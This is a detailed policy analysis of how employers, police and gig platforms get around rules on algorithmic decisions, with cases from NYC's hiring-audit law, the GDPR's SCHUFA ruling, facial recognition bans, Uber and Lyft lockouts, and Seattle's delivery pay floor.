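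A ban was most likely to hurt the group it was meant to protect when the substitutes were less precise for that group. The usual argument for banning credit checks in hiring was that Black applicants have lower credit scores on average. Bartik and Nelson's result means that this gap is little help in predicting a ban's effect. A legislature needs to know whether a credit report gives a good Black applicant a better chance to prove it than an interview does. Bans can also hurt the group when employers hold mistaken beliefs about it, as Wozniak's study of drug tests and the callback experiment on criminal records both suggest.

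How hard a firm looks for a substitute also depends on its incentives. An insurer whose prices are less accurate than its rivals' loses customers to them, so it will look hard. An employer that drops a credit check for a warehouse job may barely notice the difference. The 28 percent improvement for people in financial distress suggests that many employers did not replace the check with anything that kept those people out.

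Whether anyone detects a substitution depends on who records the banned trait. American mortgage lenders have to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex and report the answers. Researchers have used these data for decades to find lenders that avoid Black neighborhoods, and Tenev's experiment also required them. A lender that may not ask for gender cannot test its own model for gender proxies, and neither can a regulator inspecting the model.

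## How employers and agencies stay outside narrow AI laws

An employer can sometimes keep using a regulated tool by arranging or describing its decisions so that the law does not apply. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, is the best-studied case. More than three years after the city began enforcing it, nobody knows how many employers it covers.

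### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

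The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each race and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate among the groups to get the impact ratio. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 52 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is about 0.84. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

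Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under that law, an employer whose tool selects women half as often as men may post the result and keep using the tool, although the women could sue under discrimination law. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The law relies mainly on publicity, which is meant to steer applicants away from employers with bad results and lead employers to choose better tools.

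### Same tool, different duties

The law covers software that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The department's 2023 rules limit that phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies only on the tool's output, such as a score or a ranking
- the employer combines the output with other criteria and gives it more weight than any other
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached another way, including by a person

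The first situation is probably rare, at least on paper. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) could not identify any vendor whose product fully replaced human discretion in hiring. An employer's duties therefore usually depend on how much weight it gives the score, rather than on the software itself.

Suppose two banks license the same program, which scores résumés from 0 to 100. Each bank combines the score with a recruiter's rating and a mark for experience.

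| Employer | Program's score | Recruiter's rating | Experience | Audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Second bank | 30% | 40% | 30% | No |
| First bank, after merging two criteria | 40% | 60%, including experience | Not separate | No |

Someone who applies to both banks has the protection of an audit at only one. The third row shows how easily the first bank could avoid the audit too. In that row, the bank tells recruiters to count experience as half of their rating, which makes the rating a single criterion worth 60 percent. Every applicant's total stays the same, but the program's score no longer outweighs every other criterion.

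The stated weights can also misrepresent how much a program affects the ranking. Suppose the program's score counts for 40 percent of an applicant's total and a recruiter's rating counts for 60 percent. If the program's scores range from 0 to 100 while a busy recruiter rates nearly everyone between 70 and 75, the program can change an applicant's total by up to 40 points, but the recruiter's ratings differ by at most three points for most applicants. The program then decides almost the whole ranking despite its smaller weight. The rules don't define "weighted", so an employer can rely on the weight in its formula and conclude that it needs no audit.

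K.C. Halm, a lawyer, said in 2023 that if a tool leaves only 30 résumés for people to review, the employer has arguably relied solely on the tool to reject everyone else. That reading seems right, and it would bring many ranking programs within the law. But employers say that recruiters don't follow the scores blindly and sometimes look further down the list, and outsiders can't check how often they do.

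The definition also covers only programs in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that this leaves out a model whose weights someone set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate. An employer could therefore avoid an audit by replacing a learned model with a points checklist, which might predict less well. A September 2022 draft of the rules also covered a tool that served to "overrule or modify" a human conclusion, but the department later dropped "or modify". A score that moves someone from the interview list to the waiting list may now fall outside the third situation.

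The city's guidance also exempts software that scans a résumé database, contacts potential candidates or invites applications, because the people it assesses have not yet applied for a specific job. An employer can therefore use software to pick 200 people from a database of 10,000 and invite them to apply, making most of its selection before the law applies.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners and read the public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it. Groves and colleagues conclude that lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The interviews are better evidence of what companies believed than of why the department chose its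 wording, since "substantially assist" came from the council's 2021 law. The department also had a reason to limit the definition, because otherwise the rule could require an audit of any score a recruiter glances at.

### What a missing audit means

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to the websites of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates. The students acted as job seekers and had up to 30 minutes to look for the audit and the notice to applicants. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and then emailed the employers to ask about anything missed. Eighteen employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

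An employer with no audit on its website may be doing nothing wrong. It may use no such tool, or use one in a way the rules do not cover. It may have sent its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. It may also be breaking the law, through ignorance or by choice. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like this, where an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law.

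The compliance rate is very uncertain. If only the 18 employers that posted audits used tools the law covers, all of the covered employers complied. If half of the 391 employers used such tools, about 9 percent complied. The students' results fit both cases equally well. A bigger survey of websites would not help, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it and doesn't report the answer to anyone.

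Twenty-six employers replied to the emails, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. They could have been right, because the rules make it easy to fall outside the law. Some employers erred on the side of complying, and one posted an audit with a long disclaimer stating that its tool was not covered.

The auditors gave better evidence of actual violations. Several told the researchers that clients with covered tools had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These clients had accepted that the law applied to them, so theirs are not cases of null compliance. The auditors did not name the clients or say how many there were.

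Discrimination law gives employers a reason not to publish audits. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue or prompt a federal investigation. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines for ignoring Local Law 144 could total at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might therefore advise a client to risk the fine. Lawmakers could bar the use of posted audits in court, but that would remove one of the few ways an audit could help an applicant whom the tool had treated unfairly.

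### Employers that changed their practice

Within weeks of the law's start, lawyers and auditors began describing how companies avoided it. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes the auditor Paul White, who said several clients put their audits aside once the city issued its final rules in April 2023. The clients reasoned that people had enough say in their decisions to keep the software's score from outweighing everything else. White blamed a change in the definition, but the wording about weight was already in the September 2022 draft, so the clients were probably reacting to the rules becoming final.

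White knew these clients' plans firsthand, so his account is good evidence that the scope test led some employers to drop audits. It does not show that any hiring decision changed. As far as his account goes, the clients kept the same software and process. Avoiding a law this way doesn't push anyone toward a worse proxy, and applicants lose only the protection the audit would have given them.

Other companies considered turning the software off for New York jobs. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer, had seen employers discuss this but did not know whether any had done it. One of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in the city, to comply with the law. This is the most direct evidence that Local Law 144 moved decisions to another method. One reply out of 26 is too little to estimate how common the practice was, particularly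 since most of the employers contacted did not reply.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) quotes the lawyer Michael Schulman, who had heard of employers giving up AI tools they already used. Some of his clients worried that without the tools they would reach fewer diverse candidates. Private equity firms and investment banks have often hired through alumni associations and word of mouth. If a bank drops its software and goes back to calling its partners' former classmates, applicants from other schools may be worse off than they were with unaudited software.

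Nobody measured whether that happened. Schulman's clients were describing a fear, and employers who dislike a rule have a reason to warn of its side effects. They could also have avoided part of the loss they feared. They had hoped the software would point them to people they might not otherwise have contacted, and the city's guidance exempts software used only to find and contact people. An employer could have kept its outreach tool and dropped its scoring tool without needing an audit. Clients who gave up both may have misunderstood the law's scope or decided that checking it would cost more than the software was worth.

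Nobody can tell whether the audit rule did net harm in New York without knowing what share of employers switched and how well their recruiters chose candidates.

### What the published audits reveal

Few employers posted audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

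About 53 percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an audit can report dozens of ratios. If an audit reports 30 and each has a 2 percent chance of falling below 0.8, there is about a 45 percent chance that at least one will. Small groups also produce erratic ratios. An audit for the insurer The Hartford covered fewer than 150 applications for each of two jobs and included a warning that its ratios "may be volatile or meaningless".

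Missing data make the ratios harder to trust. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law lets auditors leave those people out as long as they report how many there were. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of white applicants and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, which gives a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 40 out of 150, or 27 percent, and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were Black and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2.

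Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the real audits. For 70 percent of the ratios, the lowest possible value was below 0.8. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed that people with missing data were distributed like the known applicants, the share fell to 28 percent. The audits therefore do not show that the tools discriminate, but many do not rule it out.

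Some audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. An employer using a tool for the first time may rely on other firms' data, or on invented "test data" if there is too little real data. About 16 percent of the reports used test data, and in one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. An audit like that can't show whether a tool discriminates, yet an employer can post it to comply. The rules also leave room for manipulation. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that "would give stellar results".

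Employers who published audits may also differ from those who did not, since a firm with good ratios has less to fear from posting them. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may just have stopped using the tool in the city. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general, and a year-to-year fall in the number of low ratios could result either from better tools or from more employers having stopped posting.

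### Enforcement and the changes of 2026

The city could find out more than a student searching online, but it made little effort to do so for two years. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective". The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations.

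Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The 17 problems, which involved matters such as auditors' independence and the data they used, show that the department checked badly. They are not evidence about companies that never posted anything, and one company may account for several of them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits, so their firm gains if employers expect tougher enforcement.

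The department relied on complaints, but about 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 information line never reached it. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would have missed most violations, because the department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool and explain the suspected violation. An applicant who never received a notice would not know these details, so the employers that ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract a complaint.

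Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and had rarely used it. The department replied that it had few resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Given null compliance, that lack of evidence means little, because an agency that waits for complaints would see none whether or not employers were complying. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined the two steps that would have addressed the problem most directly, which were to study why so few people complain and to create a process for finding violators without a complaint.

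The prospects for enforcement improved in 2026. Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now heads the department, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money, more staff and a new research division. His AI strategy emphasizes enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. Yet when two employment lawyers, Cunningham and Witt (2026), listed the main recent developments in August, they still chose the Comptroller's audit for New York.

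More inspectors would help catch employers that use covered tools without an audit. They could do little about an employer whose formula gives the score 30 percent of the weight and the recruiter 40 percent, because that employer is obeying the rules. Inspectors would have to obtain the hiring records and test how much the score actually determined who advanced.

New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The city could supply the number that Wright and colleagues lacked if it asks a random sample of employers, including those that consider themselves exempt, what software they use and how.

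Illinois has proposed a wider scope test. Its draft rules would require a notice whenever an employer uses AI to "influence or facilitate" a covered employment decision, according to Kilpatrick's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Issues Proposed Rules on AI Notice Requirements*. Every bank in the table above would have to give notice, whatever weights it used. The rules may also cover targeted recruitment and advertising, in which case an employer could not avoid them by using the software before people apply. An employer that used AI only to write the job posting would generally not have to give notice. The wide test would be less of a burden on employers in Illinois than in New York because Illinois would require only notice. A city that tried to require audits from every employer whose software influences a hiring decision would face much stronger objections from small firms.

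### Europe's "solely automated" decisions

European law had the same problem earlier and on a larger scale. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for example where a contract requires the decision, but the person can then usually demand human involvement and contest the result. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an employee's routine approval does not take a decision outside the rule. The employee must have the authority to change it and must consider the relevant data.

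The Court of Justice of the EU decided a harder case in December 2023, in which one company produced the score and another made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but refused to reveal which facts it used and how it weighted them, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied information to lenders.

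The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It ruled this way partly because companies might otherwise circumvent the law. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman because the lender had made the decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how the score worked. Splitting the work between two firms would have removed a right she would have had if one firm had done both jobs.

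The ruling depends on what the lender does with a score, not on how the lender describes its process. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. An employer whose recruiter rates everyone between 70 and 75 would have trouble under such a test, even if its formula gave the recruiter's rating 60 percent of the weight.

The ruling gives no figure for when a lender draws strongly on a score. A lender that refuses nine in ten people with low scores presumably does, while one that refuses three in ten may not. A rejected borrower also cannot see the refusals of other borrowers that would prove the lender's reliance on the score. The case is not evidence that lenders moved decisions to escape Article 22, since credit agencies had been selling scores to banks long before the regulation applied in 2018. The court closed a gap that the industry's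 existing structure had created, whether or not anyone had used it on purpose.

The EU AI Act has a scope test of its own. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which brings duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of work:

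- a narrow procedural task
- improving something a person has already finished
- checking past decisions for unusual patterns, without replacing human judgment
- a preparatory task for an assessment

A program that copies names and dates from résumés into a standard table would probably qualify.

The four exemptions are less generous than New York's rules because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. A résumé score does this, so a vendor could not exempt it as preparatory, however little weight employers gave it. The vendor also classifies the system by its intended purpose, and must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. Employers that use the same product as intended will therefore usually be in the same position, unlike in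 New York.

Vendors could still redesign products to fall outside the law's scope. A program that summarizes each résumé in four sentences gives no score, but a recruiter who reads only the summaries will judge applicants by what they include. If a summary leaves out a volunteer job that would have explained a career gap, the program has influenced the outcome without openly evaluating the applicant. Regulators will have to decide whether that is profiling. Because the duties are not yet in force, there can be no evidence yet on how many vendors will redesign their products this way.

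### Facial recognition bans and the police next door

Unlike most employers, police may be able to get around a restriction by getting free results from another agency that owns the tool. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin restricted it in 2020. Officers in both cities later asked other police agencies to run photographs of suspects through their systems. Douglas MacMillan reported in *The Washington Post* in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked for at least five such searches, none of which produced a match. Austin's police had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighboring force, some of which led to a suspect.

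This is firmer evidence of displacement than anything from New York's hiring law. MacMillan worked from police records of specific requests, made after the bans, for the kind of search the bans were meant to stop. The numbers are small for cities of that size over several years, which could mean that the bans prevented nearly all the searches officers would otherwise have made, or that officers usually asked by phone and left no record. The known cases are a minimum, and as with the posted audits in New York, the total to compare them with is unknown.

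The main loss from the displaced searches was accountability. San Francisco residents can vote out the officials who oversee their own police, but they have no say over the rules another county sets for its searches, such as how close a match must be before an officer acts on it. The searches did not necessarily rely on a worse proxy, since the neighboring force used the same kind of software.

San Francisco's drafters anticipated this problem and forbade departments to use information obtained from facial recognition as well as the technology itself. Officers broke the ordinance when they asked neighboring agencies for such information, as the police department acknowledged. By contrast, a New York employer that adjusts its weights breaks no rule, so an inspector with full access to its records would have nothing to punish.

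## Rules on one part of algorithmic management

New York employers could avoid the hiring-tool audit by arranging their decisions so that the law did not apply. A company that manages its workers through software can instead obey a rule in full and recover the cost elsewhere, because the same software usually controls several parts of the job. The best evidence comes from ride-hailing and delivery apps, where cities have set minimum pay and the companies log every trip.

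### What the software controls

Software can control most of what happens to a worker after hiring. A ride-hailing app controls whether a driver may log in, assigns each trip and sets its pay. It also collects passengers' ratings, which the company can use to suspend drivers or remove them permanently (the industry calls this deactivation). In a warehouse, software can set workers' shifts, assign and time their tasks, and warn those who fall behind.

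A courier's income depends on several of these controls at once:

weekly earnings = hours logged in × deliveries per hour × (base pay + tip per delivery)

Suppose a courier logs in for 40 hours a week, makes two deliveries an hour, and gets $5 in base pay and a $5 tip for each. The courier earns $800 a week. The city then requires base pay of $9 per delivery. If nothing else changes, weekly earnings rise to $1,120. But if tips fall to $3.50 and deliveries to 1.6 an hour, the courier earns $800 again. Earnings also return to about $800 if tips and deliveries per hour don't change but the app lets the courier log in for only 28.6 hours. In both cases, the company complies with the law by paying $9 for every delivery.

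The company may not be the only cause. Customers may order less when prices rise, and higher pay may attract new couriers who take some of the deliveries. The cause matters for the remedy because a city can forbid a company to lock couriers out, but it can't require customers to order more.

### New York's formula for driver pay

Uber and Lyft pay drivers by the trip and nothing for the time they spend waiting for one. A study ordered by New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission found that 85 percent of drivers earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage, according to *High-Volume Minimum Driver Pay Proposed Rules* (Glynn, 2025). Since February 2019, the commission has required minimum pay for each trip, set high enough to cover waiting time as well.

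The formula uses the utilization rate, which is the time all drivers spend with passengers divided by the time they spend logged in. The minimum pay for a trip is its cost, calculated from set rates per mile and per minute, divided by the utilization rate. For a trip with a cost of $10, the minimum pay is $20 if drivers have passengers 50 percent of the time and $16.67 if they have them 60 percent.

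According to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), dividing by the utilization rate was also meant to encourage companies to keep drivers busy, mainly by not signing up more drivers than they had work for. But a company can raise the rate without giving anyone more work. Suppose drivers log in for two million hours and have passengers for one million of them, a utilization rate of 50 percent. If the apps lock drivers out for a third of their waiting time, logged-in time falls to about 1.67 million hours and the rate rises to 60 percent. Passengers take the same number of rides, and many of the drivers are still sitting in their cars, but the minimum pay for each trip has fallen by a sixth.

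The actual rule had a threshold near which the incentive was stronger. If the industry's rate for a calendar year was at least 53 percent, the commission calculated the next year's pay as if it had been 58 percent. If it was lower, the commission used the true rate. Slipping just below 53 percent would therefore have raised the pay floor by more than 9 percent. Glynn says the commission meant this leeway to prevent lockouts, because companies got credit for 58 percent without having to reach it. But the leeway didn't help once the industry's rate was close to 53 percent. In the 12 months to April 2024, the rate was 53.3 percent.

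If the rate was heading for 52 percent, the companies could get back to 53 by restricting access enough to cut drivers' logged-in hours by only about 2 percent. On the commission's sample trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the minimum pay at the time would have been $27.69 with the 58 percent credit and about $30.88 at a true rate of 52 percent. The restriction could thus save the companies about $3 on each such trip for a year.

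### The lockouts

Uber began locking out drivers in May 2024 and Lyft followed, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. Lyft may have been partly defending itself. The commission points out that drivers locked out of one app tend to log in to the other, which then has too many drivers and a reason to start its own lockouts. Both companies had also restricted access in 2019, the formula's first year.

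Bloomberg's journalists collected evidence from drivers, and their entry for the Online Journalism Awards reports that lockouts happened at practically every hour of the week, including hours when Uber had told drivers they could work. Hundreds took place near surge zones, where more passengers want rides than there are drivers. Uber spokesperson Josh Gold said the company limited access "during times of low demand" and that drivers on average took home more money and made more trips, according to West Hawaii Today (2024). Low demand probably explains some lockouts, since a city can have too many drivers overall and too few in one neighborhood, but it is a poor explanation for lockouts at nearly every hour.

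In a letter quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Lyft's chief policy officer called lockouts "very disruptive to drivers" and said the company disliked them too. He wrote that Lyft had already stopped taking on new drivers the year before. But no regulation required lockouts, and Bloomberg estimated that without them the companies would probably have owed drivers tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars more the next year.

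Brad Lander, then the New York City Comptroller, campaigned with a drivers' union and gave a much higher figure, over $1 billion a year. About 89,000 drivers made at least 100 trips in the year to November 2024, so his figure works out to more than $11,000 each. If the companies had narrowly missed the threshold, the average driver would have to gross about $120,000 a year for a 9 percent raise to be worth that much. Even if utilization had dropped to 50 percent, the average driver would have to gross about $70,000. Bloomberg's range is easier to believe, and $100 million would still be more than $1,100 per driver.

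The estimates leave out the income drivers lost on the days they were locked out of the app. Drivers who rent a car by the week still pay for those days.

### What the city did about them

The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission changed both the pay formula and the rules on access, effective August 1, 2025, according to its *Van Hailin'*. The formula now uses a fixed utilization rate of 53.3 percent for time-based pay. The rate for distance-based pay is higher, at 68.5 percent, because drivers spend a smaller share of their miles than of their minutes without a passenger. For the sample trip, the distance part is 7.5 × $0.85 ÷ 0.685, or $9.31, and the total is about $29.07.

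With fixed rates, a lockout no longer lowers the pay floor, but the companies also lose the financial incentive to keep drivers busy that the formula was supposed to provide. If they signed up so many new drivers that true utilization fell to 45 percent, a trip that cost $10 would need to pay $22.22 to cover the waiting, and the fixed rate would require only $18.76. Drivers would lose the difference until the commission changed the fixed rate, which now takes a formal rulemaking with public comment. The commission publishes the true utilization rate, so drivers can at least see how far it is from the fixed one.

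The access rules require a company to give 72 hours' notice before restricting a driver's access on a given day. Once a driver logs in, the company must let them keep working for 16 hours, a period that restarts after eight hours off. Each violation costs the company $500, so locking out 1,000 drivers mid-shift would cost $500,000. Companies must also report the reason whenever a driver can't log in, and "supply management" is one of the categories. The commission therefore gets a kind of record that New York's hiring law never required from employers.

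A company may still cut off a driver without notice for breaking its policies, including by turning down too many trips. A company that wants fewer drivers can enforce those policies more strictly. Lyft warned in its comments on the rules that higher pay might force it to start removing drivers.

The companies also control who joins. *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) reported that by December 2025 Uber had a waiting list of roughly 10,000 newly licensed drivers and was admitting some of them. The formula's designers wanted to limit new drivers in 2018. Doing so protects people who already drive but harms those who have paid for a license and can't use it.

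The city has since tried to regulate removals as well, with a law that would stop Uber and Lyft from removing drivers without formal notice or an investigation. The companies sued in June 2026 to block the law, which they said would force them to keep dangerous drivers (BNN Bloomberg, *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law*, 2026). A federal district court blocked it, and in September several unions asked an appeals court to lift the block (Law360, *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*). Uber, Instacart and Amazon are also suing over a law that would make them more transparent when they remove workers (Lebowitz, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, 2026).

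In seven years, the city has gone from regulating pay to regulating access and then removal. Each new rule covered a control that the previous one had left with the companies. The lockout rule was a reasonable fix, but drivers lost income in 2024 before the city adopted it.

### Seattle's pay floor for deliveries

Seattle's law on delivery apps barred lockouts from the start. It took effect on January 13, 2024, and gives workers a right to log in and to refuse offers without a penalty. It also sets minimum base pay for each delivery, which in 2024 was $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, counted from when the worker accepted the offer, or $5 if that was more. A 20-minute, four-mile delivery had to pay at least $11.76. Tips and bonuses did not count toward the minimum. The law does not require direct pay for waiting, but it sets the rate per minute above the city's minimum wage to make up for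 it.

*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) measures the law's effects using records from Gridwise, an app that drivers use to track their income across platforms. It uses difference-in-differences to compare 377 regular couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle with 908 who had worked elsewhere in Washington State. Regular couriers were those who made more than about 20 deliveries a month before the law. The figures below are for these couriers.

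| | Seattle couriers before the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.87 | +$4.09 |
| Tip per delivery | $5.12 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | −26% |
| Monthly earnings from deliveries | $1,072 | No gain after the first month |

Extra payments not tied to a single trip make up most of the remaining difference in total pay. The fall in deliveries almost exactly offset the rise in pay per delivery. Couriers earned $13.93 per delivery but made only 74 percent as many deliveries, which comes to $10.31 for each delivery they used to make, compared with $10.37 before. If tips had not fallen and deliveries had still dropped by 26 percent, earnings would have risen by about 10 percent.

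Couriers seem to have spent about as many hours on the apps as before the law, although that estimate is imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, which record when each trip starts and ends, the unpaid wait between deliveries had been six or seven minutes and grew by about five. Couriers also traveled farther from one drop-off to the next pickup. An and colleagues explain in Fortune (2026) that drivers were apparently heading toward areas with many restaurants and paying for the extra gas.

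Some of the missing deliveries never happened, because the apps added fees of about $5 to Seattle orders and customers bought less. Others went to new couriers. Within three months, couriers who had started after the law made most of the deliveries in Seattle, while elsewhere in the state established couriers still made twice as many as newcomers. Anyone can download a delivery app, so higher pay per task attracts people until longer waits for tasks cancel the gain.

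In a simple model by An and colleagues, a floor on pay per task can raise earnings only if there is some limit on new workers and demand does not fall by a larger percentage than pay rises. Seattle did not limit entry, and its right to log in made a limit harder to impose. That right prevented lockouts, but it also helped to spread the available work more thinly.

New York has such a limit for drivers because the commission has stopped issuing new for-hire vehicle licenses, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Demand there may also be steady enough that higher fares would increase total spending on rides. An and colleagues cite research on New York's 2019 pay rule by Koustas, Parrott and Reich, who found that a 10 percent rise in the price of a route reduced trips by about 7 percent, which implies a slight increase in spending. A floor on pay per trip is therefore more likely to help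 drivers in New York than couriers in Seattle, provided the companies can't manipulate it.

Other research suggests that Seattle's result was not due to chance. When Uber raised pay per trip in some markets, new drivers joined, drivers waited longer between trips, and hourly earnings returned to their earlier level, according to a paper by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle. Horton also studied an online freelance marketplace that applied minimum hourly wages to a random selection of job postings. Employers became choosier in hiring and used fewer hours for each task, which canceled most of the raise.

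### How far to trust the Seattle result

Gridwise covers about a tenth of the state's platform drivers, and people who install such an app probably take the work more seriously than most. Occasional couriers in the data gained as much per delivery as the others and did not make fewer deliveries. Their estimated monthly earnings rose by about 30 percent, but from such a low base that the change could be due to chance. If the gain was real, the law moved some income to occasional couriers without improving the pay of those who relied on the work.

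The companies may also have behaved unusually because the law was new. Uber Eats and Instacart removed the option to tip at checkout in Seattle, and tips fell most on those two apps. An and colleagues note that the companies might have done this to make a higher total price easier for customers to accept. The aim might also have been to turn couriers against the law, in which case tips could recover once the companies stop hoping for repeal.

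The city has published its own, more favorable figures. *Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026), from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards, uses records that the five largest delivery companies must submit, covering all 92,801 people who worked for them in the law's first 18 months. After expenses, base pay averaged $15.98 for each hour online, including waiting time. Outside researchers had put the figure as low as $3.17 before the law. Completed offers rose 3.2 percent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

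According to GeekWire, the city objects that earlier analyses relied on incomplete or self-selected data. Company records do cover more people, but they begin when the law did, and the report makes no causal claims. The fall in deliveries that An and colleagues found came mostly in the law's second month, so the city's baseline already includes it, and a 3 percent rise a year later does not contradict it. The $15.98 figure also excludes tips, which critics say fell because of the law. With tips and bonuses, the figure is $19.98.

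There is a hint of crowding in the city's data. The average number of courier accounts active each week grew by 12.9 percent while deliveries grew by 3.2 percent, so average weekly deliveries per account fell from about 13.7 to 12.6. Some of the growth in accounts came from people who opened a second account or worked in more weeks, since the number of different people working in a quarter rose by only 2.8 percent. Records from before January 2024, in the same form and from the same companies, would settle most of the dispute.

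On the evidence so far, Seattle's pay floor raised pay per delivery but probably did not raise regular couriers' monthly income. It is less clear how much the companies' choices offset the higher pay per delivery. The companies were partly responsible for the fall in tips, while couriers waited longer between deliveries mostly because new couriers could join freely.

### Moving the tip button

In New York, the effect of the companies' choices is easier to separate from the market's, because tips fell within days of the apps changing one screen. The city's minimum pay for 70,000 app-based couriers began in December 2023. Uber Eats and DoorDash then moved the tip request from checkout to after delivery. According to the *Delivery Worker Tipping Report* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the average tip on the two apps dropped from $3.66 to $0.93 in one week and later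 fell to $0.76.

Some customers would have tipped less anyway once they knew that couriers had a minimum wage or saw a higher price. A week is too short for most customers to have learned about a pay rule, though, and tips averaged $2.17 on restaurant apps that kept tipping at checkout. Those apps may have more generous customers, so the gap between $2.17 and $0.76 is only a rough estimate of the effect of no longer offering tipping at checkout. DCWP estimates that couriers on Uber Eats and DoorDash lost $554 million in total.

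Couriers' hourly pay rose over the same period, as Restaurant Business' *NYC says DoorDash and Uber Eats cost workers $550M in tips* points out. The new screen offset part of the gain from the pay floor. The apps wanted to keep checkout prices down after the floor raised their costs, which is a defensible reason, but they did so at couriers' expense.

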